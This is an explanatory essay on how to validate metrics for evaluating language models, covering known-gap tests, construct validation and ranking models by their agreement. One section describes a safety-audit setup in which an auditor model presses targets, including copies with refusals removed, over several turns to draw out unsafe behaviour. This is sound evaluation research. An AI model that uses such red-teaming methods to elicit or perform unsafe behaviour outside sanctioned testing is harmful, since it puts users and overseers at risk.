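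Testing a metric on damaged text can expose faults that comparing it with human ratings misses. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) found that LLM judges correlated with human ratings better than the other conventional metrics it tested. But some types of damage did not significantly lower the judges' scores. This happened in 4 cases with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, 5 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10 with GPT-4o-mini.

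But damaged text tests only a metric's scoring, not its prompts. A safety metric whose prompts never elicit misbehavior will give every model a high score, however good its judge is. Researchers need to compare whole models to catch that fault.

### Three links in a chain

SimpleAudit, a tool built by Gautam and colleagues, uses three language models. The *target* is the model under test. The *auditor* plays the user and, starting from a written scenario, tries to draw out unsafe behaviour over several turns. The *judge* grades the finished conversation. For the validation, the targets were Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, each in a normal, safe version and in a copy that someone else had altered to remove its refusals. The auditors and judges came from the same family and had up to 122 billion parameters. Gautam and colleagues scored every combination in which the auditor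 and the judge were at least as capable as the target, using ten runs of eight Norwegian scenarios for each.

The first link in the chain is *responsiveness*: the safe versions should score higher than the altered copies. Gautam and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Despite the name, it has a simple meaning. Take every possible pair of one safe run and one unsafe run, and count how often the safe run scores higher, with a tie counting as half:

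$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the safe run scores higher}}{\text{all safe–unsafe pairs}}$$

A value of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 means that every safe run beat every unsafe one. Ten runs of each version make 100 pairs, so 0.98 is equivalent to two pairs in the wrong order. Only the order of the scores matters, so a judge that takes ten points off everything gets the same AUROC. These are the results for the four combinations of auditor and judge that Gautam and colleagues considered reliable:

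| Auditor | Judge | 4B target | 9B target | 35B target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 122B | 122B | 1.000 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| 35B | 122B | 0.955 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 35B | 35B | 0.970 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 122B | 35B | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.995 |

Luck is very unlikely to explain this. A score unrelated to safety would rank all ten safe runs above the ten others only once in 184,756 tries. Even the lowest value, 0.89, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.71 to 1.00, well above 0.5. However, the ten runs are repeats with the same model, so they show only that the tool reliably separates these three pairs, which are a small sample and all from one family.

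Gautam and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each model size. Otherwise, a small safe model might have scored below a large altered one because it was less capable, and the AUROC would have reflected differences in capability as well as safety.

The second link is *target sensitivity*. A metric could separate safe from unsafe models and still depend mostly on which auditor asked the questions and which judge graded the answers. To check this, Gautam and colleagues fitted a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of a target effect, an auditor effect, a judge effect and a remainder. They then calculated the partial eta-squared of each factor:

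$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{factor}}}{SS_{\text{factor}} + SS_{\text{remainder}}}$$

Here $SS$, the sum of squares, measures the variation in scores that is associated with a factor or left unexplained. The target had a value of 0.52 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.62), the auditor 0.28 (0.21 to 0.39) and the judge 0.25 (0.18 to 0.34). Each factor has its own denominator, so these values are not shares of one total and add up to more than 1. For every 100 units of unexplained variation, the target accounts for about 107, the auditor for 40 and the judge for 33. The target therefore matters most, but changing the auditor or the judge will also change the scores noticeably.

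Half the targets had lost their refusals, which alone could have put the target first, so Gautam and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the safe models. The target still came first, with 0.86 against 0.73 for the auditor and 0.69 for the judge, although the intervals for target and auditor now overlapped slightly.

This only partly answers the objection. The three safe models differed greatly in size. If they had been close competitors, the differences between them would have been smaller and the target's figure would have fallen, while the auditors and judges would have varied as much as before. A finding that the target dominates therefore applies to a particular set of models, and an agency comparing three similar models would have to check again.

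The third link is *stability*. Gautam and colleagues drew random subsets of the ten runs and measured how far each subset's average score for a scenario was from the average of all ten. For safe models, the typical distance fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 points with nine. For the altered models it fell faster, to under 2 points with three or more runs. The researchers concluded that ten runs determine a score to within about one point.

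The curve doesn't establish the conclusion, because the subsets came from the same ten runs as the average they were compared with. Leaving out one of the ten runs moves the average by exactly one ninth of that run's distance from it. The distance at nine runs must therefore be a ninth of the distance at one run, and 8.3/9 is 0.9. Any metric would show the same fall, however erratic. The single-run figure of 8.3 is more informative, because it implies that an average of ten fresh runs would typically miss the long-run value for a scenario by nearly 3 points. Averaging over the eight scenarios would reduce this to about one point if their errors were independent, so the conclusion may still be right for the overall score.

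### An auditor can be too strong

Gautam and colleagues found that a highly capable auditor can make models harder to compare. When they used GPT-5 as the auditor, it pushed the safe models so hard that their scores were almost the same. Similarly, an exam on which everyone scores close to zero may show that all the students have gaps in their knowledge, but it can't show who knows most. An auditor that is too weak fails because it never puts the models under pressure. The researchers recommend matching the auditor's ability to the range of models under test.

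The effect appeared even with smaller auditors. With the 35B judge, replacing the 35B auditor with the 122B one lowered the AUROC for every target, from 0.970 to 0.890 for the smallest target. The altered copies already scored near the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall, while the stronger auditor lowered the safe models' scores towards theirs.

A team that used a known-gap test to choose the auditor with the highest AUROC would therefore tend to pick the gentler one, even though the stronger one had uncovered more unsafe behaviour. Gautam and colleagues use the AUROC to check that a setup works and advise against using it to choose between auditors. They also want every score reported with the auditor's name, because a vendor could make its model look safer by picking a weak auditor. If the choice is public, anyone can rerun the scenarios with a stronger one and publish the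 result.

A judge can rank models correctly and still grade the worst failures as minor, which a public agency could not accept. To choose a judge, Gautam and colleagues therefore counted how often each one gave a mild grade to a conversation that GPT-5 had graded as severe. The 4B judge did so 44% of the time, the 35B and 122B judges about 10%, and GPT-5 itself 4% when it graded the same conversations again. But this measures agreement with a stronger model, so it misses any mistakes that GPT-5 shares with the smaller judges.

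### Applying the chain to Petri

A validation method that approved everything would be worthless. Gautam and colleagues tried theirs on Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic built to discover worrying behaviour rather than to rank models. Petri grades each conversation on 38 dimensions, such as "concerning" and "admirable". They ran it with the same scenarios, models and number of repeats, and checked whether any dimension passed all three links.

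The "concerning" metric had an AUROC of at least 0.99 for every target and every combination of auditor and judge. Its scores were stable, and they varied more with the target than with the auditor or the judge.

Two other dimensions failed for different reasons. "Unprompted bizarre behaviour" was stable and depended almost entirely on the target, yet its AUROC was 0.83 for the 4B model, 0.39 for the 9B model and 0.54 for the 35B model. Its scores reflected a real difference between models, but in size rather than safety. "Admirable" scores were lower for the copies altered to remove refusals, but they depended at least as much on the judge (0.26) as on the target (0.20).

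Stability was the easiest requirement to meet. Thirteen of the 38 dimensions never registered anything in these conversations, and a dimension that always gives the same score is perfectly stable. Another eight registered something in fewer than 5% of conversations, and three more were active but responded neither to the removal of refusals nor to model size. That left 14 that could help to compare models, of which four responded only to size. If an agency averaged all 38 into a single "safety score", most of the dimensions in it would either not help to compare models or measure something other than safety.

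The Petri results are good evidence that the chain can reject a bad measure and that no single link would have been enough. They do not validate Petri as a whole, because Gautam and colleagues took only three dimensions through the chain in detail and aimed only to show that at least one would pass.

### Falling when quality falls and holding when it does not

Every test so far checks whether a metric changes when it should. A metric should also stay the same when nothing important has changed. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test for both in *AutoMetrics*. Their system builds metrics for new tasks, such as judging travel plans, from fewer than 100 human ratings. To check these metrics, they have a language model produce two kinds of rewrite for each output. For the first, the model proposes up to three ways to make the output worse on the quality being measured, then applies them either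 subtly or obviously. For the second, it rephrases the output, reorders it or swaps in synonyms without making it worse.

*Sensitivity* is the share of outputs whose score falls after damage. If $s_i$ is the original score of output $i$ and $s_i^{\text{worse}}$ its score after damage, then

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[s_i^{\text{worse}} < s_i\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the score fell and 0 otherwise. *Stability* is 1 minus the average change after a harmless rewrite, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

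$$\text{Stability} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|s_i - s_i^{\text{same}}\right|$$

For example, a metric might score four answers at 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6. After the answers are damaged, they score 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.3. Three of the four scores fall, so sensitivity is 0.75. After harmless rewrites, the original answers score 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7. The average absolute change is 0.05, so stability is 0.95.

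Either test alone is easy to pass. A metric that gives every text 0.7 is perfectly stable but has no sensitivity. A metric that compares each text word by word with the original will give a lower score after any damage, but the score will drop just as much when someone replaces "begin" with "start". Researchers who tested this second metric only on damaged text would think it excellent, but it would rank models by how closely their wording matched the original.

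Across three tasks (simplifying sentences, answering as a chatbot and planning trips), the metrics of Ryan and colleagues detected between 81.0% and 97.8% of the damage, compared with 50% for random scores. They were also significantly more stable than random scores, but random scores are easy to beat, and the procedure makes stability somewhat easier to achieve. The rewriting model is instructed to return the text unchanged if any edit would harm it, and a metric will usually give identical texts the same score.

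The two formulas can also give high scores to a metric that cannot tell damage from rephrasing, because sensitivity depends only on the direction of a change and stability only on its size. A metric that dropped by 0.001 after every edit, for example, would have a sensitivity of 1 and a stability of 0.999. Comparing the average drop after damage with the average change after a harmless rewrite would reveal the problem.

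The *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) applies the same idea to the verdicts of LLM judges. The verdict should flip when the harness rewrites an acceptable answer to clearly break the rubric, and stay the same when it changes an answer's layout, wording or length without affecting its quality.

The chain of Gautam and colleagues covers only part of this second half. They vary the auditor, the judge and the run, none of which should affect a safety score much, but they never change the target in a way that leaves its safety unchanged, such as by making it chattier or more formal. A safety metric that penalised chatty models could therefore pass all three links.

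### What passing leaves open

The usual objection to known-gap tests is that a metric can pass by detecting the wrong difference, since two versions of a model may differ in more ways than the researcher had in mind. For example, a crude safety metric that searches for phrases like "I can't help with that" would separate normal models from copies without refusals almost perfectly, but it would also give its highest score to a model that refused to explain how vaccines work. Even an AUROC of 1.00 on such a test is therefore not enough to show that a metric measures safety.

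In the Petri results, for example, the "needs attention" dimension passed all three links, although Petri's designers include it as a distractor and do not intend anyone to use it as a measure. The chain showed that its scores followed the removal of refusals, came mainly from the target and were stable, but could not show that they measured safety.

A metric that detects a large known gap may still miss small ones. In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) scored five language models' answers to 11,528 Reddit questions by comparing them with Reddit users' replies. As a known-gap test, they also paired each question with an answer to a different question. Cosine similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning, separated real from mismatched answers by a large gap of about 2 standard deviations, but it separated the five models by less than 0.1. Perhaps the five were about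 equally good, since three LLM judges also separated them only weakly. Either way, the metric was not useful for choosing between them, even though it had passed the easier test.

The results of Ryan and colleagues show the same contrast. On the three tasks where their metrics caught most of the damage, the metrics' rank correlation with human ratings of ordinary outputs was only 0.32 to 0.37 with the better of the two judge models. *Litmus* (2026), which describes another system for generating metrics, calls the two kinds of evidence complementary. A drop in score after damage confirms that a metric responds to broken outputs, but a separate check is needed to confirm that it tracks quality in real ones.

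Gautam and colleagues concede most of this. They accept that passing the chain doesn't establish construct validity in the setting where an agency will use the model, so a good score may still say little about real-world safety in Norwegian public services. Removing refusals tests only one kind of safety. Local experts still have to decide whether the scenarios cover the right dangers, and a high score does not certify that a model is safe or complies with the law. The chain supports the narrower claim that differences in score come from the models' behaviour rather than from noise, the auditor or the judge.

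They argue that this narrower claim has to come first. If a metric's scores depend mainly on which judge graded the answers, it is pointless to ask experts whether its scenarios are realistic. An agency that ran the chain first could discard such a metric before consulting the experts. But this argument depends on the chain's ability to catch bad metrics, and three dimensions of Petri are a small sample. Gautam and colleagues suggest building deliberately useless metrics and checking that the chain rejects them. The phrase-searching metric would be a good first test.

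## The case for construct validation

A metric that only searches for refusal phrases can pass a known-gap test of safety. Construct validation is meant to catch such mistakes. The evaluator asks what else the metric might be measuring, in this case willingness to refuse, and looks for a situation where measuring that would give different scores from measuring safety, such as a model that refuses harmless requests.

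One such check rules out only one rival explanation, and there are usually others. Supporters of construct validation therefore want many varied predictions about how a quality should behave, and they trust a metric more as its scores fit more of them. They don't need a trusted ranking of models or a perfect standard. Expert ratings, known-gap tests and other metrics all have flaws, but if those flaws differ, a single flaw is unlikely to explain why a metric agrees with all of them.

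### Why one standard is not enough

Cronbach and Meehl developed construct validation for personality tests, which had no adequate criterion. One of their examples is a test of "compulsive rigidity" that records whether patients count the dots in a drawing. The test could be compared with a psychiatrist's ratings, but the psychiatrist might have called one patient rigid partly because he straightened a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters, so it is arbitrary to treat the ratings as the standard for the test. If the two agree, the sensible conclusion is that both reflect something in common.

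Expert ratings of a chatbot's advice have the same weakness. An expert who reads an answer for a few minutes sees only a small part of what makes advice helpful, and usually doesn't learn what happened to the person who followed it.

To show how evidence can build up without a criterion, Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Its scores also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense a student is (0.45), with how much painful electric shocks impair students' thinking (0.55), and with another anxiety questionnaire (0.68). They barely correlate with social class or career aims, although they should if the test measured ambition. Anxiety explains these results together better than ambition does, but no single result would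 have been enough to decide between the two.

Cronbach and Meehl use the term *nomological network* for the expected relationships that link a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. A small network for helpfulness might include the predictions that users who get more helpful answers finish more of their tasks, that adding a wrong step to a recipe lowers its helpfulness score, and that translating the rubric into French does not change the models' ranking. Correct predictions about very different situations are stronger evidence of validity than the same number about similar ones, because a rival explanation is less likely to fit them all.

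A network can show that a metric is better than the standard its makers started with. Psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence test because its scores matched teachers' judgements. Once enough other evidence supported the test, they no longer assumed that it was wrong whenever a teacher disagreed.

### Four kinds of evidence

Different parts of the network need different evidence, and the usual names for them are as follows.

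*Content validity* is how well the prompts and rubric cover the quality being measured. The AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a benchmark built from its questions would therefore not test how well models handle larger numbers.

*Criterion validity* is how well scores match an outside standard. The standard can be measured at the same time as the scores, such as expert ratings of the same answers, or later, such as whether patients followed the advice correctly.

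*Convergent validity* is how well different measures of the same quality agree. If an LLM judge and a reading-comprehension test for users both measure clarity, they should tend to favour the same models.

*Discriminant validity* is how well measures of different qualities can be told apart. A clarity score that is almost identical to the accuracy score for every model adds almost no information beyond the accuracy score.

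### Two qualities, two methods

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, showed why convergent and discriminant evidence have to be examined together. Every score depends partly on the quality being measured and partly on the method of measuring it. In a 1934 study they discuss, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty, and the two ratings correlated at 0.74. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children may have formed one overall opinion of each classmate and used it for both ratings, a halo effect. An LLM judge that scores accuracy and clarity separately could likewise base both scores on one overall opinion of the response.

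Their remedy is to measure at least two qualities by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Suppose 60 language models write summaries, and both an LLM judge and a panel of editors score each model for accuracy and clarity. These invented correlations would support the judge's scores:

| | Judge: accuracy | Judge: clarity | Editors: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: clarity** | 0.35 | | |
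| **Editors: accuracy** | 0.70 | 0.25 | |
| **Editors: clarity** | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

Scores from the two methods correlate at 0.70 for accuracy and 0.65 for clarity, which is the convergent evidence. These correlations should also be higher than those between measures that share neither quality nor method (0.20 and 0.25), and they are. A harder requirement is that they exceed the correlations between different qualities measured by the same method (0.35 and 0.30). Campbell and Fiske found that many psychological tests failed this requirement. They also wanted the correlations among qualities to follow the same pattern for every method, but checking that properly takes at least three qualities.

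Now compare two other sets of results:

| Correlation between | Judge tracks its own method | Scores track general strength |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy and editors' accuracy | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Judge's clarity and editors' clarity | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Judge's accuracy and judge's clarity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Editors' accuracy and editors' clarity | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| Judge's accuracy and editors' clarity | 0.28 | 0.85 |
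| Judge's clarity and editors' accuracy | 0.27 | 0.84 |

In the middle column, the judge gives each model nearly the same score for accuracy and clarity, and its accuracy scores match the editors' clarity scores about as well as they match the editors' accuracy scores. Both of the judge's scores seem to reflect the same overall impression.

The right-hand column is easier to misread. A researcher who measured only accuracy would find a correlation of 0.86 between the judge's scores and the editors', which looks better than the 0.70 in the first matrix. The other correlations show that the judge's accuracy score predicts the editors' clarity score almost as well, so there is little evidence that it measures accuracy in particular.

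This pattern may arise because better models are both more accurate and clearer, or because the judge and the editors both reward polished writing. Campbell and Fiske faced the same ambiguity in a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that measured each with both words and pictures. About 61% of the systematic variation came from a factor common to all four combinations. That factor could have been general workshop experience or skill at multiple-choice tests, and they called it "uninterpretable" until someone tried methods that differed more and qualities that were more independent. With language models, an evaluator can make the qualities more independent, for example by instructing one strong model to write clear summaries with false details and another to write accurate summaries in unclear prose.

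A measure can also fail because the quality it is meant to measure is not distinct from other qualities. Three parts of an old test of social intelligence had an average correlation of 0.28 with one another, but 0.36 with the parts of a test of general mental alertness. A benchmark of "emotional intelligence" in language models could have the same defect, and its makers would not discover it by comparing the benchmark only with similar ones.

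### Must the quality exist?

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that a test is valid only if a real attribute causes the differences in its scores. Correlations are at most evidence of this, so the paper rejects networks of correlations as the foundation of validity.

To see why causes matter, consider a useless metric that reports only how many parameters a model has. Its scores would correlate with most tests of reasoning, because larger models usually reason better. But if a developer improved a model's reasoning through further training, the score would not change, so reasoning does not cause it. A network would eventually reveal the problem too, if someone included the right prediction. Borsboom and colleagues' definition directs attention to that prediction from the start, and so favours experiments that change one quality and hold the rest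 steady.

Their definition is harder to apply to a broad quality such as helpfulness, which may not be a single attribute. An evaluator who accepts the definition can still validate metrics of narrower qualities, such as accuracy and tact, and state that the weights in any overall score are a choice. For most practical purposes, this seems better than arguing about whether helpfulness is real, and it makes the causal experiments easier to design.

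### What benchmark designers check

The review by Bean and colleagues gives some idea of how often researchers do this work. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out unsuitable papers, and 29 experts examined the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark's makers claimed to measure, what tasks they used, how they scored the answers and what they concluded.

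Most papers (78.2%) defined the quality they measured. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their questions from readily available data, which is weak evidence of content validity. Only 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others that measure similar qualities, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity. That figure is generous, since it includes papers that only suggested their design captured what users want. It is also approximate, because when two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and most of those it covered used answer keys, so its findings apply less to metrics with LLM judges.

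Of the paper's eight recommendations, the closest to Campbell and Fiske's argument is to measure only the intended quality. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format such as JSON, so a model that reasons well but misplaces a bracket may lose marks for reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries.

Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that even in psychology, few researchers follow the field's own advice to quantify construct validity with nomological networks, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

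### Strong models do well at everything

Convergent evidence may be too easy to find among language models. Better-trained models tend to do better at arithmetic, history and sarcasm alike, so almost any two benchmarks correlate. Evaluators need some way to separate the quality a metric is meant to measure from general ability.

The simplest is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two scores $x$ and $y$ would be related among models with the same general strength $g$:

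$$r_{xy\cdot g}=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xg}^2)(1-r_{yg}^2)}}$$

Suppose that the judge's and the editors' accuracy scores in the right-hand column above each correlate at 0.90 with general strength. Controlling for general strength then reduces the correlation between the two sets of scores from 0.86 to (0.86 − 0.81)/0.19, or about 0.26.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried a more ambitious method on 4,395 openly available models. The scores came from 19 multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects, and the average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. Kearns started with a latent factor model, the kind psychologists use for intelligence tests. It treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus an error:

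$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ is the list of one language model's 19 scores, $f$ is its level on each hidden ability (Kearns used five), $L$ contains the weights, and $e$ contains the errors. For convergent validity, two mathematics tasks should both have large weights on the same ability, and for discriminant validity, a history task should have a smaller weight on that ability.

One factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. An earlier study of the same leaderboard had found a similar factor and named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns suspected that it mainly reflected model size, and built a "structured capabilities model" in which the hidden abilities could depend on the logarithm of the number of parameters, and scores rose with ability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. In this model, three factors accounted for most of the shared variation (41%,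 36% and 14%). Kearns interprets the first as simple counting and parsing, the second as reasoning and a feel for meaning, and the third as keeping track of many steps.

Kearns concludes that size created the illusion of a general factor, but the results don't establish this. A version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Size also explained only 47% of the variation in that factor. When Kearns removed the part of each score that size could predict, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Size is a crude measure of strength because it doesn't reflect how long and how well a developer trained the model.

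The new model's predictions were promising but inconclusive. Kearns hid one task at a time, fitted the relationship on the lowest 80% of its scores and predicted the rest. The new model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the main existing method and 3.56 for size alone. It beat the existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but a difference this large could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.64). All the tasks were multiple-choice, so the findings may not extend to open-ended answers.

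Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) asked a narrower question in *Gold vs. Translation*, one that evaluators can answer with far fewer models. Developers often translate MMLU, an American test of general knowledge, to compare models in other languages. They checked whether the translated test could replace tests written in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. They first predicted 29 models' scores on a local test from the models' size and reading comprehension in the language, then measured how much adding the translated MMLU score improved the prediction.

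Rank agreement alone would have been misleading. The translated test had a similar Kendall's tau with Swedish entrance and professional exams (0.89) and with Danish citizenship tests (0.82), but adding the translated test explained a further 12.8 percentage points of the variation in the Swedish exam scores and only 0.9 points in the Danish ones. It gave no statistically significant improvement on questions about Swedish people and events, though those were also the only questions without multiple-choice answers.

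A small improvement can still be a large share of the variation left to explain. For the Estonian school exams, size and reading comprehension already explained 95.4% of the variation, so the translated test's further 2.4 points were about half of what was left. Controlling for strength can also remove part of what the evaluator wants to measure, since strong models may be more helpful because they know more. The adjusted figures show how much a metric adds to what general strength already explains, but the unadjusted ones are still relevant to a buyer who just wants the better model.

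### Advice about a river

Economists who do stated-preference research have worked for decades with even less to check their results against. A cleaner river, for example, has no market price, so to estimate what it is worth to the people who live near it, they describe a policy and a tax and ask people how they would vote. They then test whether the votes make sense. Alexander and Kling applied this method to language models.

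Alexander and Kling used a published survey about water quality in the Upper Mississippi, Ohio and Tennessee river basins. They asked six models to advise a family of four on whether to vote for a policy. Each policy would make one of three improvements in one of three places: the family's own watershed, another watershed of the same size, or the whole region, which was about 25 times larger and included their home. The tax was one of ten amounts from $20 to $3,000 a year for five years, and the family's income was $35,000, $75,000 or $200,000. They ran every combination ten times on each model, for 16,200 votes in all. They defined a policy's value as the lowest tax at which fewer than half the votes were yes.

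Economic theory predicts how the answers should change, though not what the right value is. Support should fall as the *price* rises. A policy should be worth at least as much as a smaller one it contains, which economists call a test of *scope*. Willingness to pay should rise with family *income*. Alexander and Kling call agreement with these predictions theoretical validity, a part of construct validity. They presented the models as advisers because a person willing to pay less for a larger policy may have odd preferences, whereas an adviser who recommends doing so has made a mistake.

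Two older models failed the price test for a family earning $75,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times in the watershed scenarios, even at $3,000 a year, and GPT-4o mini still voted yes 87% of the time at that price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o responded to price when the watershed was somewhere else but hardly at all when it was the family's own. For the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, yes votes fell to 0% and 8% at $3,000, as theory predicts.

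The scope tests gave mixed results. The models almost never valued a smaller improvement above a larger one that included it, and they always valued the distant watershed less than the local one when a comparison was possible. But Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region below the local watershed inside it in five of eight comparisons, while Sonnet 5 and Terra never did. Only one of the five failures was statistically significant in a second analysis, so the evidence against the two older models is weaker here than on price. Value did not fall with income in any of 69 comparisons.

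Some of these passes mean little. If a model votes yes to everything, its votes can't show that it values one policy above another, and many values were above the highest tax in the survey. Alexander and Kling always listed "No" before "Yes", so Haiku's votes might reflect option order rather than its view of the policy.

Changing the format of the question exposed a different problem, which an evaluator who used only one format would have missed. In an earlier round, they asked the four older models to name the highest tax a family earning $100,000 should accept. Haiku's typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, although it had voted yes to $3,000 for a poorer family. Reasoning before answering multiplied Haiku's figures by 2.8 and GPT-4o's by 2.3.

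That comparison did not include the newest models. Their values were about four times (Sonnet 5) and six times (Terra) as high as those of the people in the original survey. This could mean that the models give bad advice, but people's answers to such surveys are uncertain too.

### From answers to metrics

Alexander and Kling were testing models, not metrics. To test a metric in the same way, an evaluator treats its scores as the answers and asks whether they change when they should:

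| Test of a model's advice | Similar test of a helpfulness metric |
|---|---|
| Support falls as the tax rises | The score falls as an answer gains more wrong steps |
| A policy is worth no less than a smaller one it contains | Removing a necessary step never raises the score |
| Value rises with the family's income | A cheap hotel scores higher when the user has little money |
| Voting and naming an amount give consistent values | Rating answers singly and comparing them in pairs give the same order |

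A judge that gives nearly every answer four out of five is like Haiku voting yes at every price. The damaged and rephrased texts that Ryan and colleagues used for AutoMetrics are a simple version of these tests. A fuller set would also vary the user's circumstances and the scoring format.

The comparison with economics is limited because theories of helpfulness are much less developed than the theory of demand. Under the theory of demand, a model that assigns a lower price to strictly more of a good is wrong. If a metric lowers an answer's score after someone adds a correct warning, the metric may have failed, or the warning may have made the answer tedious. Evaluators should therefore begin with predictions that few people would dispute.

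Even a metric that passes all these tests may rank models wrongly. Alexander and Kling note that a model could pass their tests by recommending a fixed share of income, reduced for distance, without weighing the policy. Similarly, a metric that counted words would always lower the score when someone removed a step. Padding an answer with irrelevant sentences would expose this metric, but the evaluator would first have to suspect that it was measuring length. The tests narrow the range of acceptable metrics, but two sound metrics could pass them all and still disagree about which model is better, because one gives more weight to completeness and the other to brevity.

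Evaluators can also explain away a failed prediction. Cronbach and Meehl list three possible causes: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was badly designed. A developer who likes a metric will be tempted to blame the theory every time. Cronbach and Meehl allow revisions to the theory but require new data to test them. It also helps to write predictions down first, as Alexander and Kling did for the income and whole-region tests before running their second round.

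Evidence based on a network also persuades only people who accept that network. *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 122 studies of chatbots and similar systems and noted that researchers use one name for different constructs and different names for the same one. If one hospital counts blunt honesty as part of helpfulness and another counts it as a lack of tact, the same results could validate a metric for the first and not for the second. The hospitals can share the data, but each has to judge the metric against its own definition.

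## The case for ranking models from their agreement with one another

Ranking models from their agreement needs only the models' own answers. An evaluator gives several models the same questions and counts how often each pair gives the same answer. Models that know the answer will agree on it, while a model that guesses will agree less often with everyone. If these agreement rates are enough to rank the models, the evaluator can check a metric against the ranking without paying anyone to label or rate answers. The evaluator also avoids relying on a theory of how a quality such as helpfulness should behave, which construct validation needs and a hospital or a developer can reject.

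Ranking models from their agreement with one another takes little effort to repeat for every new model, and it works on newly written questions that no model can have seen in training. But the best argument for it is the mathematical result that, under the right assumptions and with enough questions, we can work out how accurate each model is from their agreement.

### Three models and no answer key

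Suppose three models answer a long list of yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer to half of them is yes. Each model is as likely to be wrong when the answer is yes as when it is no. Their errors are also independent, so one model getting a question wrong doesn't change how likely the others are to get it wrong.

Code yes as +1 and no as −1, and write $y$ for the correct answer and $x_i$ for model $i$'s answer. The product $x_i y$ is 1 when the model is right and −1 when it is wrong. If the model's accuracy is $p_i$, the average of that product is

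$$s_i = p_i - (1-p_i) = 2p_i - 1$$

Call this the model's strength. It is 0 for a model that guesses and 1 for a model that is always right. Because $y^2 = 1$, the product of two models' answers, $x_i x_j$, equals $(x_i y)(x_j y)$. Independence means that the average of this product is the product of the averages:

$$E[x_i x_j] = s_i s_j$$

The left-hand side is the share of questions on which the two models agree minus the share on which they disagree, so calculating it doesn't require an answer key.

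Say models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. Then $s_1 s_2 = 0.48$, $s_1 s_3 = 0.32$ and $s_2 s_3 = 0.24$. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only model 1:

$$s_1^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

Model 1 therefore has a strength of 0.8 and an accuracy of 90%. The same steps give an accuracy of 80% for model 2 and 70% for model 3. Strengths of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 would produce the same agreements, so the evaluator also has to assume that the models do better than guessing.

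The Dawid–Skene method (1979) extends this idea to larger groups and to questions with several possible answers. It still assumes that errors are independent, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) points out that this assumption fails when models share mistakes.

### When two models share mistakes

Keep the three accuracies at 90%, 80% and 70%, but let models 2 and 3 have some misconceptions in common, perhaps because they learned from similar data. They are now both wrong on 15% of the questions instead of 6%, and they agree on 80% instead of 62%. The formula treats the extra agreement as a sign of accuracy:

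| | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when models 2 and 3 share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| Model 2 | 80% | 80% | 97% |
| Model 3 | 70% | 70% | 82% |

The best model comes last. Asking more questions would only make the wrong estimates more precise.

With three models, the data don't reveal shared mistakes, since three agreements can nearly always be explained by three strengths. A fourth model allows a check: if errors are independent and $c_{ij}$ is the average product for models $i$ and $j$, then $c_{12}c_{34}$, $c_{13}c_{24}$ and $c_{14}c_{23}$ must all be equal. In the original example, all three would be 0.096 for a fourth model with 75% accuracy and independent errors. If models 2 and 3 share mistakes, $c_{14}c_{23}$ rises to 0.24, and the evaluator can tell that the errors are not independent.

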